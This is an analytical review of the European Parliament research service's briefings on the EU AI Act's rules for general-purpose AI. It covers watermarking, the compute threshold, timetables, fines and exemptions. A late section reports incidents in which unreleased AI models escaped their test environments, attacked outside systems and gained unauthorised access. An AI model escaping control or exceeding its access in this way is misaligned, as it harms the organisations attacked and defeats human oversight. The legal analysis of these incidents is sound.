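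The Center for Data Innovation's *The AI Act's AI Watermarking Requirement Is a Misstep in the Quest* (2024) argues against the marking duty and quotes the briefing's line about technical limitations as something that "even" the research service had found. The quotation is accurate, but the conclusion does not follow from it. The Act requires marking only as far as it is technically feasible, and it accepts metadata, fingerprints and other methods besides watermarks. The Center also doubted whether reliable watermarks for text were possible. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, developers have since started to watermark text to comply with an EU code of practice that took effect in August 2026, although adoption does not prove that the watermarks are reliable.

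*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined how 50 widely used image generators marked their output before the rules applied. The researchers made at least two pictures with each, usually one of a PhD student and one fake photograph of Donald Trump at McDonald's, and checked the files, the documentation and any available code. They found machine-readable marking in 19 systems (38%), though some of these marked only some of their images. Twelve used metadata. Nine systems (18%) put a visible label on the picture, but users could remove it in five, leaving four (8%) with a label that stayed. The researchers could find hidden watermarks only where a public detector existed, so the true share with some marking may be higher.

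Eight of the ten companies that ran their own model in their own product marked their images. Only 11 of the other 40 systems did, and most of those 40 were apps and websites built on someone else's model. The November compromise would have placed the marking duty on the model's provider, but the adopted Act places it on the provider of the finished system, so it now falls on the companies that were least likely to mark their images.

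## 2024 to 2026: the final editions set against the law

In the third edition, from March 2024, Madiega could describe an agreed text instead of three rival positions. The fourth edition, from September, repeats the third's passage on general-purpose AI almost word for word, including its mistakes.

### The duties

| | Madiega's account | Articles 51 to 56 of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| All GPAI models | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training content, and an EU representative for foreign providers | The same |
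| Open-source models | Exempt from some duties, "i.e. disclosure of technical documentation", unless they pose systemic risk | Exempt from both kinds of documentation and from naming a representative, unless they pose systemic risk |
| Models with systemic risk | Notifying the Commission, assessing and reducing risks, reporting serious incidents, cybersecurity | The same, plus evaluating the model, including adversarial testing |
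| Codes of practice | Providers can rely on a code; those with systemic-risk models who stay outside must show other adequate means of compliance | The same, but every provider who stays outside must show other means, unless it follows a harmonised standard |

In the open-source row, Madiega corrects the second edition's impression that open models would be largely exempt, but does not say which duties remain. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the exemption covers only points (a) and (b), the two documentation duties. Developers of open-source models must therefore still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.

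The omission of the evaluation duty matters more. This duty, listed first in Article 55 as quoted in the compliance guide *GPAI models*, requires a company to run adversarial tests on its own model and record the results. Madiega does mention incident reports, but companies file these only after something has gone wrong.

His example for the copyright policy is also wrong. He writes that providers must respect copyright "including through state-of-the-art technologies (e.g. watermarking)". Article 53 of the Act mentions state-of-the-art technologies without that example, and their purpose there is to find and obey a "reservation of rights", the notice by which a copyright holder opts out of text and data mining. A crawler that reads such notices on websites would qualify. A watermark in a model's output identifies it as machine-made, but doesn't help a photographer whose pictures were used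 to train the model. The example could make sense if photographers put their opt-outs into their own watermarks, but Madiega doesn't suggest this. Elsewhere in both editions, he correctly lists watermarking among the ways to mark AI-generated content.

### Operations and operations per second

Madiega's worst technical error is to treat the threshold that decides which models carry the extra duties as a measure of speed. Madiega gives the threshold as 10^25 FLOPs and explains the unit as "floating-point operations per second". An endnote adds that FLOPs "measure a computer's processing speed". The Act instead counts the total number of arithmetic steps in a model's training, however long they take. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the measure as "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training".

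The two are related by a simple formula:

total operations = operations per second × seconds of training

Suppose a cluster of chips sustains 10^18 operations per second, which would take roughly 2,500 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed. The cluster reaches 10^25 operations after 10^25 / 10^18 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. A cluster ten times as fast would take under 12 days, and one a tenth as fast would take more than three years. The Act would presume that all three resulting models have high-impact capabilities.

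On Madiega's reading, the presumption would apply only to a developer with a machine that performs 10^25 operations per second, equivalent to ten million of the clusters in the example. Nobody has such a machine, so the presumption would never apply.

Lawmakers chose the total number of operations used in training because it grows with model size and the amount of training data, both of which tend to make a model more capable. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 operations.

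The confusion is common because the abbreviation for the speed (FLOPS) differs from the plural of the total (FLOPs) only by a capital S. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, published in the same month as the third edition, correctly describes both the European threshold and the American one of 10^26 as amounts of computation used to train a system. Madiega also cites the American figure, which comes from President Biden's executive order on AI, revoked by President Trump in January 2025.

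A member who only wanted to know that the largest models carry extra duties could ignore the slip, but it would hinder anyone trying to judge whether 10^25 was the right threshold, which was already in dispute.

### The critics, and a missing risk

Both editions report three academic criticisms of the final text. Philipp Hacker, who had argued in 2023 for regulating applications rather than models, welcomed the Act but thought the 10^25 threshold too high. He also expected substantial compliance costs, especially for small companies that make narrow AI models, and unnecessary red tape where the Act overlaps with industry-specific rules. Kutterer wanted a robust taxonomy showing how a model's risk class relates to its capabilities. Helberger and her co-authors asked for more rights for people harmed by AI and clear conditions for research organisations to qualify for the Act's research exemption.

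Madiega no longer mentions the calls for a pause or the fear of "societal-scale risks similar to nuclear weapons", which had half a sentence in the 2023 edition. He may have cut them to save space, but by then the Act's recitals covered part of this concern. Recital 110 lists, among possible systemic risks, help with making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, loss of control and models that copy themselves. Madiega summarises systemic risk as negative effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This is close to the Act's definition, but members could not have learned from it that the law they were voting on was concerned with models escaping control.

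### Is 10^25 still the right number?

Madiega gives no reason for Hacker's view that the threshold is too high. One good reason is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, a model as capable as one trained with 10^25 operations in 2024 would need only 2.5 × 10^24 in 2026 and would fall below the threshold.

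The legislators expected this. According to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, training computation is only "one of the relevant approximations" for capability, and Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. Madiega correctly says in his endnote that the figure should change over time, but it is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

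Developers have also proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on this measure. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on text from the company's own codebase. The loss, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If better methods caused such a change, a regulator who tracked only the operation count could miss it.

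In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. The Act's total includes both the initial training and this later stage.

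*Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal paper, lists other ways to choose which models to regulate, such as test results, revenue and the number of users. The Act already allows for some of these. Under Annex XIII (reproduced on Better Regulation's *Annex XIII* page), the Commission can designate a model below the threshold after considering its size, data and other criteria. Madiega's endnote mentions this power, which makes an outdated threshold less dangerous if the Commission uses it. Kutterer's request for a clear link between capabilities and risk classes therefore remains more relevant than the argument over a single number, because the Commission needs such a link for every model it designates individually.

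### The timetable

| In the 2024 editions | What happened |
|---|---|
| GPAI rules apply 12 months after entry into force | They applied from 2 August 2025 |
| Penalties apply at the same time | The Commission could not fine GPAI providers until 2 August 2026 |
| Codes of practice ready within nine months, so by May 2025 | The final GPAI code came out in July 2025 |
| Standards bodies to deliver by January 2025 | They were late |
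| High-risk rules apply after 24 months, or 36 for AI in products under existing safety law | The EU postponed them in July 2026 |

The first row was easy to get right because the date was in the Act, and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page confirms it. The second row shows that the briefing omitted an exception in Article 113, which brought in most penalties after a year but not fines on providers of general-purpose models. Anyone who relied on the briefing would have expected the Commission to be able to fine these providers a year earlier than it could.

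Madiega also leaves out the size of those fines, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. He gives only one figure, 7% or €35 million, and applies it to banned practices and to breaches of "requirements on data". In the adopted Act, that maximum covers only banned practices. The Commission's 2021 proposal applied the top fine to both, so he probably carried the phrase over.

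The code was delayed twice, and in April 2025 the Commission's *GPAI guidelines consultation* (2025) still gave May or June as the expected date. The template for summaries of training content came out in the same month as the code. Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) explains that signing the code is voluntary but providers must use the template.

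Madiega was right to call timely standards "key" to implementing the Act, because companies need them to know in detail what a high-risk system must do. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the legislators cited delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities as reasons why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. In November 2025, the Commission had proposed postponing the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the latest for the areas listed in the annex, such as employment, and until August 2028 for products. The duties for tools that screen job applicants were therefore delayed, although the companies that make the underlying models already had duties of their own.

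The same regulation relaxes the duty to train staff in AI and bans AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The fourth edition's list of banned practices, written in 2024, is therefore no longer complete. The Parliament still offers that edition on its website as its briefing on the Act.

Madiega made the fourth edition more useful to members by adding that they can still object to standards and to the Commission's delegated and implementing acts. He does not mention that only an objection to a delegated act binds the Commission. Changing the 10^25 threshold requires a delegated act, so the Parliament could block a change.

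### The research exemption and the 2026 inquiries

In both editions, Madiega writes that the Act does not, in principle, apply to systems and models before they go on the market or into service. In 2026 this exclusion, which had looked like a technicality in 2024, became the main legal question in the first big test of the rules.

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that unreleased models had left their test environment without human direction and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Reuters reported on 31 July that the Commission was in talks with both companies (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The Commission gained its enforcement powers two days later.

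By September, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were under investigation. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose AI models, found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission says only that it is assessing the replies.

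Some lawyers think the Act does not cover these incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The definition of a GPAI model, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. On this reading, OpenAI's unreleased models were not yet GPAI models under the Act, and OpenAI had no duties under it for them.

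There are two main arguments on the other side. Article 2(8) also says that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, a sentence Madiega leaves out of his summary. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment and starts operating in the real world. But the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, in order to gather data, and an unplanned escape fits that definition poorly.

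The Commission argues instead that a company's internal use of a model might already count as placing it on the market, and it intends to decide case by case. Recital 97 gives this some support, because it excludes purely internal use only if that use is not essential for serving customers and does not affect people's rights. A company that uses an unreleased model to write the code for its products might fail the first condition, and a hack of outside systems might fail the second. But a recital only helps to interpret a law, and a failed containment test is hard to describe as placing a model on the market.

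The Commission's argument looks the stronger of the two, though a court could reject both. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that a case-by-case approach was "not enough for legal certainty" and that the Act would need an update if the exemption went that far. Helberger and her co-authors had asked for clearer conditions in early 2024. A model already on sale would be an easier case, since the exemption covers only the period before sale.

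The Commission's options if it won are also disputed. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told MLex that the AI Office cannot keep a model off the European market and can at most impose fines. However, Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Scannell is right to the extent that a fine backs up such a request. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web that refusing an information request or giving misleading answers is "finable on its own", so the companies' replies carry a separate legal risk.

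Madiega's sentence fairly summarized the general rule, and he did not need to foresee any of this. But because it omitted the exception for real-world testing, readers would take the companies' interpretation for settled law.

### Lawyers and scholars as readers

People outside the Parliament also rely on the briefings. In their article on general-purpose AI, Gstrein and colleagues cite "Madiega, 2024" alongside papers by Smuha and her co-authors and by Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius as works that have comprehensively discussed the arguments for and against the risk-based approach, and they do not repeat the debate themselves. Madiega's section on the approach largely summarises those two papers and one by Ebers and others, so citing Madiega adds little to the other two references. The article came out on 1 August 2024, a month before the fourth edition, so Gstrein and colleagues must have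 read an earlier one.

Lawyers have used the briefings as a summary of the law. Diritto Bancario, an Italian site on banking law, hosts a copy of Madiega's fourth edition, including the mistake about operations per second. The American Inns of Court site hosts the second edition under the file name "exhibit 9 eu artificial intelligence act", although it dates from June 2023, when the act was still a bill. That edition describes the Parliament's opening position on foundation models, much of which was dropped in the negotiations.

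Madiega writes that the definition of AI is "not intended to cover simpler traditional software systems or programming approaches". This limit comes from recital 12 of the Act, but he gives no quotation marks or reference, so readers could easily credit it to EPRS rather than the legislators. A law firm advising a client on whether a spreadsheet tool counts as AI should cite the recital, since a court would give the briefing no weight.
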